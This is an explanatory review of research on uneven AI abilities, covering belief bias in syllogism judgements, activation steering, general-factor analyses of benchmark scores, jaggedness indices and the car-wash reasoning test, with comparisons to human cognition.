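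Poddar and colleagues also report gaps of up to 47 points in weaker models, but these are unreliable. The researchers counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, so most arguments were invalid when logic and belief agreed and valid when they conflicted. A program that always answered "invalid" would show a 52-point gap without having any beliefs. The model with the largest gap, Llama 3.2 3B, accepted only 16 per cent of the valid arguments, so its gap may mostly reflect a tendency to answer "invalid".

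Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, used a more balanced set of 1,280 syllogisms. Their measure averages the effect of belief on accuracy for valid and invalid arguments. It runs from 0, when belief has no effect, to 1, when judgements depend entirely on belief. The people in the 1983 experiments would score about 0.47. Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.35 when it answered immediately and 0.10 when it reasoned step by step. Qwen3-14B scored 0.21 and 0.01 in the same two conditions.

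### Changing the model from the inside

Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked inside the models for a cause of the bias. They subtracted a model's average internal activity when it judged an argument invalid from its average activity when it judged one valid. The result was a direction for validity, and they found a direction for truth in the same way. The similarity of the two directions was between 0.48 and 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Adding the truth direction while a model was judging an argument often reversed its verdict on validity. The researchers suspect that the overlap comes from training texts, in which valid arguments usually have true premises. But the two directions were about as similar when models reasoned step by step, so written reasoning must reduce the bias in some way other than separating them.

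To separate validity from truth, the researchers added the difference between a model's typical activity on the two tasks. In Qwen2.5-32B this cut the content effect from 0.35 to 0.07 and left accuracy almost unchanged. Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried a similar method on eight small models in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*. It helped six of them when the prompt contained no examples. The smallest model, with a billion parameters, rose from 58 to 74 per cent correct. A version that adjusts the change to each argument also worked on models that had not responded.

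These experiments provide unusually direct evidence of competence without performance. The simpler version adds the same numbers for every argument, so those numbers contain no information about whether a particular argument is valid. If accuracy rises by 16 points, the model must already have contained some of that information without using it.

Another way to remove content effects comes from the SemEval-2026 competition, which asked teams to judge syllogisms in up to 12 languages and ranked the teams by accuracy relative to content effect. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) scored perfectly on the basic English task. Their system used fixed text patterns and a language model to reduce each argument to its form, then looked the form up in a table of the 24 valid ones. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, combined language models with a logic solver.

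Such systems are useful, but the table or solver supplies logic that the language model may lack. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that a model with four billion parameters showed a strong content effect on its own but became useful when it only had to translate arguments for a logic program. It also warns that the ranking can penalise accurate systems too heavily, because the test set is small and the score is very sensitive to small content effects. In *Thinking in Schemas*, Ranaldi, Ranaldi and Zanzotto (2026) substantially reduced the content effect by teaching models to follow explicit reasoning schemas, which keeps the reasoning inside the model.

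### What to infer from a failure that depends on wording

Someone who fails the vowel version of the task but solves the under-age drinking version can recognise which cases would break a rule, at least in some settings, so the failure does not show a general inability to reason about rules. But Cosmides's participants looked for cheaters even when logic required different cards, so success with the drinking rule does not show that the person knows the logic of "if" and merely slipped on the vowels. They may have a real ability that applies to fewer problems than the logical form suggests.

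The same caution applies to a language model. Its training texts probably include the drinking-age puzzle many times, so a correct answer to that version is weak evidence of reasoning. Failing the abstract version is also weak evidence of inability, especially if the model had to answer without working through the problem. The models in these studies are smaller or older than the leading systems of late 2026, so we can infer little about those systems from their error rates.

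A tester could learn more by giving the model Cosmides's reversed rule, with new content and clear instructions to test only the rule's literal wording. A model that applies the logic of "if" should choose different cards when the rule is reversed, while one that looks for cheaters should keep choosing the same ones.

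## Measuring how uneven AI systems are

A language model may solve a hard mathematics problem and then misjudge which of two lines is longer. Researchers who compare AI models with people call this unevenness jaggedness. Measuring it means asking whether models that beat others on one task also tend to beat them on other tasks, and whether any single model has a mix of strengths and weaknesses that a person might have. Models could resemble people in one of these respects but not the other, because the correlations used to answer the first question compare models only with one another.

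### A general factor across models

Developers test their models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with known answers. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) treated these scores like intelligence test results, analysing 591 models on 12 tests of mathematics, reading, reasoning and specialist knowledge. All 66 pairs of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance. They report that in people the average correlation is 0.45 to 0.50 and the general factor accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variance.

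Part of this difference comes from the tests. None of the 12 measured spatial ability, and a narrower set of tests usually gives higher correlations. For example, the verbal parts of the Wechsler scales correlate at 0.55 to 0.60 in people. The models' scores also contain less measurement error, because a model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired. Correcting for error, as Spearman did, raises the average human correlation from about 0.48 to between 0.54 and 0.61, depending on how reliable the human tests are, but raises the models' average only from 0.73 to 0.75. The models' general factor is still stronger after this correction, but the gap is smaller than in the raw figures.

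Another problem is that many models are modified copies of others. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates, partly by comparing names, so some closely related models probably remained. They got very similar results with two larger samples.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks in a different set. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types. So a model's score on a coding test predicts its score on a mathematics test almost as well as it predicts its score on another coding test.

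A smaller study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), found that models' abilities were less unified. It analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and three factors described the scores better than one. The three were comprehension (33 per cent of the variance), predicting the next word (31 per cent) and reasoning (17 per cent). But 29 models are very few for such an analysis, and the three factors fitted the scores rather poorly.

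Burnell and colleagues also found that models with instruction tuning, extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, tended to be better at reasoning (r = 0.44) but worse at predicting text (r = −0.50). The weaker text prediction is not very surprising, since the training moves a model away from imitating ordinary text, but the results suggest that the same change can improve one ability and harm another.

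### Old models, new models and size

Most of these studies pool models from different years, which inflates the correlations. Newer models are usually larger and better trained, so they do better on almost everything. Similarly, vocabulary and running speed would correlate strongly in a group of children aged five to fifteen, because both improve with age. Psychologists avoid this problem by comparing people with others of the same age.

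Suppose release date accounts for 60 per cent of the variance in each of two scores, and the remaining parts of the two scores are unrelated. The scores will still correlate at 0.6. A general factor could therefore appear even if, among models released in the same month, skill at one task did not predict skill at the other.

Krakauer measured how much this matters, using models released between 2019 and 2025. For 19 of them, he had scores on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, science, coding and two levels of mathematics. The first principal component, a weighted average that captures as much of the variance as possible, accounted for 90 per cent of it. Release date alone accounted for 47 to 72 per cent of the variance, depending on the benchmark. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first component's share fell to 77 per cent and the average correlation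 between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71.

The 77 per cent figure is hard to compare with the 40 to 60 per cent usual in people, because a first component always accounts for a larger share of the variance when there are fewer tests. Five tests with the average human correlation of 0.48 would give a first component of 58 per cent. The average correlation is a fairer comparison, and at 0.71 it is still well above the human figure.

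Model size has a similar effect to release date. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found an average rank correlation of 0.64 among 19 reasoning tasks, which fell to 0.48 after allowing for size. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in such data is largely a stand-in for size and disappears from a statistical model that includes size. But the factor was also missing from a version that left size out and only rescaled the scores, so the rescaling may have removed it.

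So even among models of the same age or size, those that are good at one thing tend to be good at many others. Krakauer thinks this tendency has been weakening. He grouped the models into four periods and calculated the first component of their scores on four benchmarks for each period.

| Period | Models | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79 per cent |
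| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92 per cent |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80 per cent |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64 per cent |

He thinks the general factor was strongest when every company was improving its models in the same way, by making them larger and training them on more data, and that it weakened as companies began to specialise and to train models to reason at length before answering.

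The last figure provides almost no evidence because it comes from only four models. When Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores of seven models, the first component still reached 64 per cent about one time in twenty, even though shuffling removes any real general factor. Chance would produce such a figure more often with four models. He accepts that the data cannot confirm a second factor in this period.

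The earlier fall, from 92 to 80 per cent, is better supported, but it may partly be a ceiling effect, because by 2024 the best models scored close to full marks on some of these benchmarks. A similar effect complicates Spearman's law of diminishing returns.

Krakauer also reports that after he removed the first component, the five benchmarks mostly correlated negatively, at −0.24 on average. He takes this as a sign that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. However, the first component weighted the benchmarks almost equally, so the five remainders add up to roughly zero for every model. Five such remainders will correlate at about −0.25 on average, whether or not there is any trade-off. The pairs that still correlated positively may be more informative. These included competition mathematics with graduate-level science (0.59) and school arithmetic with coding (0.53).

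### One ability or many investments

Psychologists disagree about whether one mental capacity causes the human general factor, and there is a similar disagreement about AI models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities, either of which would make benchmark scores rise together. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers fund work on all of them because customers want them all.

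A second dimension in Epoch's data is weak evidence for the contingent world. The first component explained about half of the variance in scores on benchmarks created since 2023, and the second was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on the second were good at long tasks that involve using a computer, but relatively poor at vision and the hardest mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the top five models were all versions of Claude from 2024 and 2025, while the bottom five were all OpenAI models. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and computer tasks, and these versions had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

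A better test would be a benchmark of something no developer has trained for. If general capability still predicted the scores, that would be evidence for the deep world. But outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, so they cannot be sure which tasks are unusual for it.

### A shared factor without a human profile

A general factor, however strong, does not give any model a human profile. The table shows four invented models, with z-scores relative to people.

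| Model | Recalling facts | Visual puzzles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | −6 | 8 |
| B | +3 | −5 | 8 |
| C | +4 | −4 | 8 |
| D | +5 | −3 | 8 |

Across models, fact recall and puzzle-solving have a perfect positive correlation, so one factor accounts for all the variance. Yet every model is 8 standard deviations better at facts than at puzzles. If the two abilities correlate at 0.3 in people and the bell curve holds that far out, about one healthy person in 70 billion would have a gap this large, and only about 8 billion people are alive.

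The correlation does not reflect this gap because it depends only on how far each model is from the average model. Adding 8 to every score in the puzzle column would give all four models perfectly even profiles without changing the correlation.

Real models show a milder version of this pattern. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, confirmed a general factor in 156 models, then gave ten models and a few people three tests adapted from clinical ones. In one test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and loses points for needlessly searching the same box again. Eleven people averaged 0.88 out of 1 on the hard picture version when they had to remember their moves, and nearly 1 when they had a record of them. The models always had the record, but several still scored close to zero on the hard picture version. GPT-5's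 score on a picture version rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description that contained no new information.

People therefore had trouble remembering where they had looked, while the models failed to make good use of a picture they were given. Eleven people are too few to set precise human norms, but the small sample doesn't explain a difference as large as that between a score near zero and one near 0.9.

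Different models also tend to share the same strengths and weaknesses, as they did on the clinical vision tests. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) used 19,535 test questions to estimate how well six AI systems could handle eight kinds of mental demand. The systems' abilities varied more between kinds of demand than between model families. Some of the variation between demands may come from the scale, because a high demand on memory may not be as hard for people as a high demand on social understanding. Prunty and colleagues suggest profiling workers in the same way, which would help to test this.

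### The jaggedness index

To put a number on a model's unevenness, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, start from z-scores. For each task $i$, they compare the model's score $x_i$ with the human average $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and cut off extreme values at a limit $C$, for example 3:

$$z'_i=\max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

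The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these scores across the $N$ tasks:

$$J=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z'_i-\bar z'\right)^2}$$

A model has an index of 0 if it is two standard deviations better than people at every task, or two standard deviations worse at every task. With only two tasks, the index is half the gap between the model's standardized scores.

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind illustrate the index with two Gemini models. The mathematics test is the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question contest. Human contestants averaged 6.24 correct answers with a standard deviation of 3.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.20, so its z-score is (13.20 − 6.24)/3.5 = 1.99. The other test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. People averaged 64.2 per cent with a standard deviation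 of 22.8, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41 per cent.

Morris and colleagues do not calculate how many people have gaps as large as the models', but the formula for the difference between two z-scores gives an estimate. The estimate depends on how closely the two abilities correlate in people.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (z-score) | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| Visual puzzles (z-score) | −1.02 | 0.47 |
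| Gap | 3.01 | 1.82 |
| Jaggedness index | 1.50 | 0.91 |
| People with a gap at least as large, if the abilities correlate at 0.3 | 1 in 90 | 1 in 8 |
| The same, if they correlate at 0.5 | 1 in 380 | 1 in 15 |

On these two tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro's profile would be rare in a person but far from unknown, and Gemini 3 Pro's would hardly be unusual.

The index makes both models seem less human than this, because its zero point is a perfectly even profile, which hardly anyone has. If the two abilities correlate at 0.3, the average person would have an index of about 0.47. The average also rises with the number of tasks, from about 0.40 with two to 0.65 with ten for abilities that correlate at 0.5. An index is therefore hard to interpret without the human average for the same tasks.

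Two tasks are far too few to describe a model, and a different pair could easily give a different result. Morris and colleagues present the figures only as an illustration. The two human groups are also not comparable. AIME contestants are strong mathematics students who qualified through an earlier contest, while the people who solved the puzzles were not selected for mathematical talent. Compared with the general population, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, which would make their indexes 2.01 and 1.26.

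The index also falls from one model to the next partly because both tests have a maximum score. The maximum on the AIME is 15, a z-score of 2.50, and a perfect score on the puzzles is a z-score of 1.57. A model with full marks on both would have an index of 0.47, the same as the average person's. Any model that gets close to full marks on both tests will therefore look smooth, however uneven it might be on harder ones.

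Capping extreme scores can hide growing unevenness. With a cap of 3, a model with true z-scores of 6 and 0 counts as 3 and 0, and its index is 1.5. If its successor scores 12 and 1, it counts as 3 and 1, and the index falls to 1.0 although the true gap has grown from 6 to 11. Morris and colleagues cap scores so that a single superhuman skill does not dominate the index, and they acknowledge that the choice of cap is somewhat arbitrary.

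*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes another scale, the percentage of people a system outperforms on each of ten mental faculties. Percentages are easier to understand than z-scores, but they have the same limit at the top, since a system gets 100 whether it beats everyone narrowly or easily. The paper also stresses that a model's results can vary widely when it repeats a task. A gap between two abilities may therefore be partly noise unless testers run each task several times.

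*Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with the Wechsler test for adults. Too many of the models' scores were at the top or bottom of the human scale to track their progress, so the researchers built a new scale from the spread of scores among models. The new scale can track progress, but it no longer compares models with people. On such a scale, models A to D would average zero on both facts and puzzles, which would hide the very large gap between the two that all four models share.

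### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues provide a broader profile, defining artificial general intelligence by comparison with a well-educated adult. They took ten abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, chose tasks for each and made each ability worth ten points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
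| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored at least as well as GPT-4 on every ability, but its scores were slightly more spread out, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points compared with 2.7. The spread narrowed between the two Gemini models, so whether models are becoming more even seems to depend on the tasks and the scale. GPT-4's unevenness may also be understated, because it scored zero, the lowest possible score, on four abilities.

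These points show how much of a list of tasks a model can do. They are not z-scores, which would show how far it is from the average person, and a real adult would probably not get full marks. We therefore cannot use them to calculate how rare GPT-5's profile would be in people. People with severe amnesia, such as H.M., have roughly the same combination of good general knowledge and no new long-term memories, but healthy adults do not.

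Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead. A system could score 90 and still be badly impaired if the missing ten points were all for storing memories, so they recommend reporting the whole profile. The total also depends on the choice of equal weights. In August 2026 the project's official page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the framework has no published scores for the models of 2026.

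### People and models on the same four scales

A statistical model from September 2026 adds groups of people as test-takers to Epoch's index, which summarises each AI model's benchmark results in one number. One number does not work well once people are included. On very hard science questions with four possible answers, skilled people from outside the field score 22 per cent, slightly less than guessing would give, while the best AI model scores 95 per cent. On abstract visual puzzles, most people score close to full marks and many AI models do badly.

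A single scale of ability cannot put people below the models on one test and above them on another, just as it cannot explain a double dissociation between two patients. The new model therefore gives each test-taker four abilities. Its description corresponds to the following formula for the expected score of test-taker $i$ on benchmark $j$:

$$E(s_{ij})=g_j+(1-g_j)\,\sigma\!\left(\sum_{k=1}^{4}a_{jk}\,\theta_{ik}-b_j\right)$$

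Here $\theta_{ik}$ is test-taker $i$'s level on ability $k$, $a_{jk}$ is how much benchmark $j$ depends on that ability, $b_j$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $g_j$ is the score from guessing. The S-shaped function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If a test-taker's weighted abilities add up to the difficulty of a four-option test, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the expected score is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or about 63 per cent. Because the formula adds the abilities together, strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

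The developers named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most. On scientific knowledge and reasoning, the best AI models had an 85 to 95 per cent probability of being ahead of every human group, including committees of experts. The developers think this mostly reflects how much the models can recall, not how well they would do science. On long practical tasks such as programming, the best models had reached about the level of a skilled non-specialist. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average person but were still behind experts. Humans lead on the fourth ability, which covers older question-answering tests, but this means little because nobody has given those tests to the leading models.

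These results depend heavily on assumptions, because the data are sparse. Only 6 per cent of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of abilities. The developers therefore required experts to be at least as good as non-experts at everything, and slightly favoured solutions in which each new version of an AI model improves on the last. Experts have mostly taken the hard science and mathematics tests, not the puzzles, so their lead on puzzles may be due largely to this requirement.

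Even with these assumptions, the ten final runs gave different results. The best AI models came out above the average person on abstract puzzles in six runs and below in four.

The human groups also consist of different people who took different tests. An average over many people hides how uneven each person's abilities are, so the four scales cannot show whether anyone has a profile like a leading AI model's. To find out, researchers would have to give the same people all the benchmarks, as psychologists do with the parts of an intelligence test.

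## Whether AI unevenness differs in kind from human unevenness

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's model. Two months earlier, three technology workers in San Francisco had connected four leading models to a Toyota Corolla and told each to drive through a small course of cones in a car park. *These Tech Workers Made ChatGPT Drive a Toyota Corolla* (Gault, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol drove only a few metres. GPT-6 Astra finished the course after a lot of troubleshooting.

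Most people who can do research mathematics can also drive, so a model that can do the mathematics but not drive looks inhuman. But a mathematician who had never had a driving lesson might not get much further than the models did. Researchers disagree about how to interpret such contrasts, partly because they mean different things by "unevenness".

### Strange intelligence and savant systems

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in various environments. The more kinds of goals and environments an intelligence covers, the more general it is. They call an intelligence familiar if it resembles ours in what it does or in how it works. They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make.

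They also argue that no single scale can rank all intelligent systems, because any choice of weights for the different abilities would be arbitrary. Suppose a model is three standard deviations above the average person in mathematics and three below in vision. With weights of 60 per cent for mathematics and 40 per cent for vision, the model is 0.6 above average overall, but swapping the weights puts it 0.6 below.

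This is a strong argument against ranking people and machines together, but a weaker one against ranking people alone. People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, so different sets of tests rank them in much the same order. The correlations between human skills are substantial, and a few savants hardly change them, although Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe the correlations as poor and suggest that savants challenge the idea of a general factor.

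The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term "savant systems" for AI systems that surpass people at some things and fall well short at others. She warns that anyone waiting for AI to become just like us before it becomes superintelligent may be caught off guard. The word "savant" fits the contrast between strengths and weaknesses, but human savants usually have one or a few exceptional skills, whereas a chatbot has broad knowledge.

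The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, that in people, being good at one thing often predicts being good at similar things, but that this isn't true of AI. Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "inherently anthropocentric" because they count a model as jagged only if its strengths and weaknesses differ from the typical human pattern. If AI models were the standard, people would be jagged. Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, accepts that people are jagged relative to each other, but worries that AI may be jagged "in an alien way" that our institutions cannot handle.

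We can make much of this dispute testable by asking how large the gaps are, which abilities go together, whether failures occur on nearly identical tasks, what causes the gaps and whether training closes them.

### How large the gaps are

Brain injury is the closest human comparison for the size of the gaps between an AI model's abilities. D.F.'s scores for grasping blocks and for estimating their width were about five standard deviations apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gap between mathematics and visual puzzles is smaller, and a few healthy people would have a gap as large as Gemini's. But AI models have many gaps at once, as the clinical vision tests showed.

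It is unclear whether the gaps are growing. Coey thinks they are, because the best performance keeps rising while every model still makes basic mistakes somewhere, but he offers no measurements. The jaggedness index fell between two Gemini models, but it caps extreme scores. Human norms also don't cover the highest levels of performance. Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis in 167 years, so there is no human average or spread for converting that success into a z-score.

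A large gap between an AI's abilities does not by itself show that AI unevenness differs in kind from human unevenness. A gap that would be extraordinary in a healthy adult may be smaller than one caused by a brain injury.

### Which abilities go together

Mitchell's claim is wrong if it is about differences between models, since models that are better at coding are usually better at mathematics too. It is more plausible if it means that a model's level on one task, judged by human standards, is a poor guide to its level on a closely related task.

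For example, in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to write a web application for practising three chess endings, each winnable in one move. The models could write hundreds of lines of working code for a board with draggable pieces, but they often set up impossible positions. In one, it was White's turn although Black was already in check. The program had loaded a chess library that could have caught the mistake. Mineault and colleagues think a novice programmer might struggle with the draggable pieces but would at least check that the endings worked. They did not test novices, but this seems likely.

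Christopher, the language savant, is perhaps the closest human case, since he could translate a foreign sentence without seeming to mind that the result made little sense. Like the models, he did a difficult part of the task well but didn't make a seemingly easy check of the result. Christopher is extremely unusual, though, while all three models had trouble with the chess endings.

### The walk to the car wash

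*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts that in February 2026 someone asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. All four recommended walking, but the right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there.

Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports a larger test by Opper, a company that provides access to AI models. Each of the 53 models answered the question ten times. Only five were right every time, and 33 were never right. Opper also put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5 per cent gave the right answer, drive. Some of those who got it wrong may have clicked a button without thinking.

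Some models gave different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was right four times out of ten. The instructions given with the question could matter even more. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials of a follow-up test when the question came with a short set of reasoning instructions. When the same instructions were part of a longer prompt, it was right in none of 20 trials with one version of that prompt and six of 20 with another.

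People can also fail one version of a problem and solve another, as with Wason's card task. The calendar savant R.N. is a closer match, since he knew the weekdays of dates in some years but not in later years with identical calendars. The human test of the car-wash question does not show whether the same person would change their answer, because it measured only how answers divided within a group.

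A correct answer can also be misleading. Someone who always prefers to drive will pass the car-wash test without thinking about the car. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small change removes a hidden requirement. If you are going to the car wash to buy a gift card, for example, you can leave the car at home. They measured

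$$S=p_A-p_R$$

where $p_A$ is how often a model chooses the option that meets the requirement when the requirement applies, and $p_R$ how often it chooses the same option when it does not. A model that always drives scores 1 − 1 = 0, although it gets every ordinary car-wash question right.

| | Requirement applies ($p_A$) | Requirement removed ($p_R$) | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
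| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.) The human score is probably too high, because Li and colleagues kept only questions on which these raters mostly agreed. Even so, the best model did about as well as the raters.

In a separate experiment with seven models whose internal probabilities were available, the researchers varied the distance to the destination. The models' preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way whether the errand required a car or was a trip to a coffee shop. Needing the car made the models more likely to recommend driving at every distance, but it did not override the effect of distance. Six models recommended walking to a car wash 100 metres away and switched to driving only at distances between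 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving, apparently because it had little preference for walking even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away.

The mistake had become less common by mid-2026 but had not disappeared. When an object had to be at the destination, as in the car-wash question, the ten models in the table's study met the requirement 73 per cent of the time on average, compared with at least 92 per cent for other kinds of requirement. GPT-5.4 met it 47 per cent of the time. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the models recommended driving 46 per cent of the time on average. Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car* later polled 35 models, of which 22 recommended walking to the car wash and 12 recommended driving.

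Somewhat newer models also fail on related questions. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out but contain numbers that invite a calculation, such as refuelling an electric car at a petrol station. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap 54.8 per cent of the time, compared with 45.5 per cent for GPT-5.5. The researchers had rewritten and selected the questions to cause failures, so these figures do not show how often the models fail in ordinary use. None of these tests included GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4, so it is not known whether the leading models of late 2026 still recommend walking.

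These failures resemble human errors more than they first appear to. The short distance in the car-wash question attracts attention much as vowels and even numbers do in the card task. The dependence on surrounding instructions may be more unusual, but researchers have not tested people in the same way.

### Where the gaps come from

Human gaps can come from injury, as in H.M., from unusual development, as in dyslexia, or from a lot of practice at one thing, as in many calendar savants. Mineault and colleagues think AI's gaps come mainly from thin training data and a shortage of tests. People's texts and pictures show what they did but rarely how they noticed a mistake, changed their strategy or decided what to check. The researchers use the term "cognitive dark matter" for mental functions that affect behaviour but are hard to infer from it.

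Mineault and colleagues examined the 37 benchmarks that developers used when launching GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found that few tested abilities such as flexible thinking or social reasoning. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they used an existing classification that had already labelled those abilities "rarely explored" in AI. A shortage of benchmarks for them is therefore not very surprising. A better test would be to add the missing data by training models on recordings of people's eye movements, spoken thoughts and brain activity, as they propose. If the gaps in the rarely explored abilities then narrowed more than other gaps, their explanation would gain support.

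The rewards used in training probably matter too. Morris and colleagues suggest that training on tasks with automatically checkable answers may increase jaggedness. Mathematics suits such training because a computer can check a proof, but checking whether advice about an errand makes sense is harder to automate.

A common alternative explanation is that evolution shaped human abilities but not AI's. Coey points out that AI has made steady progress on abilities that evolution presumably favoured in humans, including recognising faces and using language. The difference in origins may be real, but it does not predict very well which abilities will lag in AI.

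Missing knowledge does not explain every failure. Wu and colleagues found that models often knew the relevant fact when asked about it without the distracting task. However, they tested this on cases in which the model had noticed the problem and gone along with the request anyway, so the result provides little evidence about cases in which the model raised no objection. Those cases made up 31 per cent of Claude Opus 4.7's answers.

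The closest human comparison is therefore uneven practice or poor teaching, not injury. A child who reads badly after bad lessons has not lost an ability, and neither has a model that never acquired one. But the comparison is loose, because a child comes to those lessons with a human body, human interests and years of everyday experience.

### Whether training closes the gaps

D.F. improved only a little after her injury, but people with no special talent learned to name the weekday for a given date in one short lesson. Training has also closed many of AI's gaps, including GPT-3's trouble with arithmetic. On Wu and colleagues' traps, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 44.5 per cent and Opus 4.7 scored 54.8 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI on unfamiliar puzzles, describing "a meaningful step change" in dealing with new environments, though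 OpenAI chose which praise to include.

People also learn new skills much faster than current models do. Mineault and colleagues note that teenagers learn to drive in about a dozen hours, while current models need retraining on large amounts of data to learn something new.

Reliability on long tasks has improved in one respect but not in another. Suppose a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured by how long the task takes a person. Its chance of success then falls exponentially with length, and the length at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time, $t_{80}$, has a fixed relation to the length at which it succeeds half the time, $t_{50}$:

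$$\frac{t_{80}}{t_{50}}=\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5}\approx 0.32$$

Mineault and colleagues found a ratio of about 0.3 for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and about 0.2 for models from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos. Between GPT-4 and Mythos, $t_{50}$ grew 240-fold, from 4 minutes to 16 hours. The ratio in people is about 0.04, so their success falls much more slowly as tasks get longer. They see this difference between models and people as a gap that training has not closed since GPT-4.

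On these figures, models fail in a different pattern from people, but not clearly a worse one. With a $t_{50}$ of 16 hours and a ratio of 0.2, a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about three hours. People with the same $t_{50}$ would reach 80 per cent only on tasks of about 40 minutes. The human ratio may come partly from pooling people who know how to do a task with people who don't.

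### Unreliability that users cannot see

For users of an AI system, the location of its gaps can matter as much as their number. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares a model's knowledge to a bridge resting on pylons. The model is reliable near a pylon, where it has learned the answer, and less reliable in the middle of a long span, where it estimates the answer from distant examples.

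Suppose the bridge alternates between spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80 per cent of the distance on the long ones, so the average span underfoot is

$$0.2\times 2+0.8\times 8=6.8\text{ metres}$$

If spans over 6 metres are too dangerous, the bridge seems safe when judged by the simple average of its spans, but most of it is unsafe. A benchmark can mislead in the same way if it gives each span equal weight. Someone who can see the pylons can cross the short spans and avoid the long ones, which is why Gans thinks a signal of when to trust a model can be as valuable as a better model.

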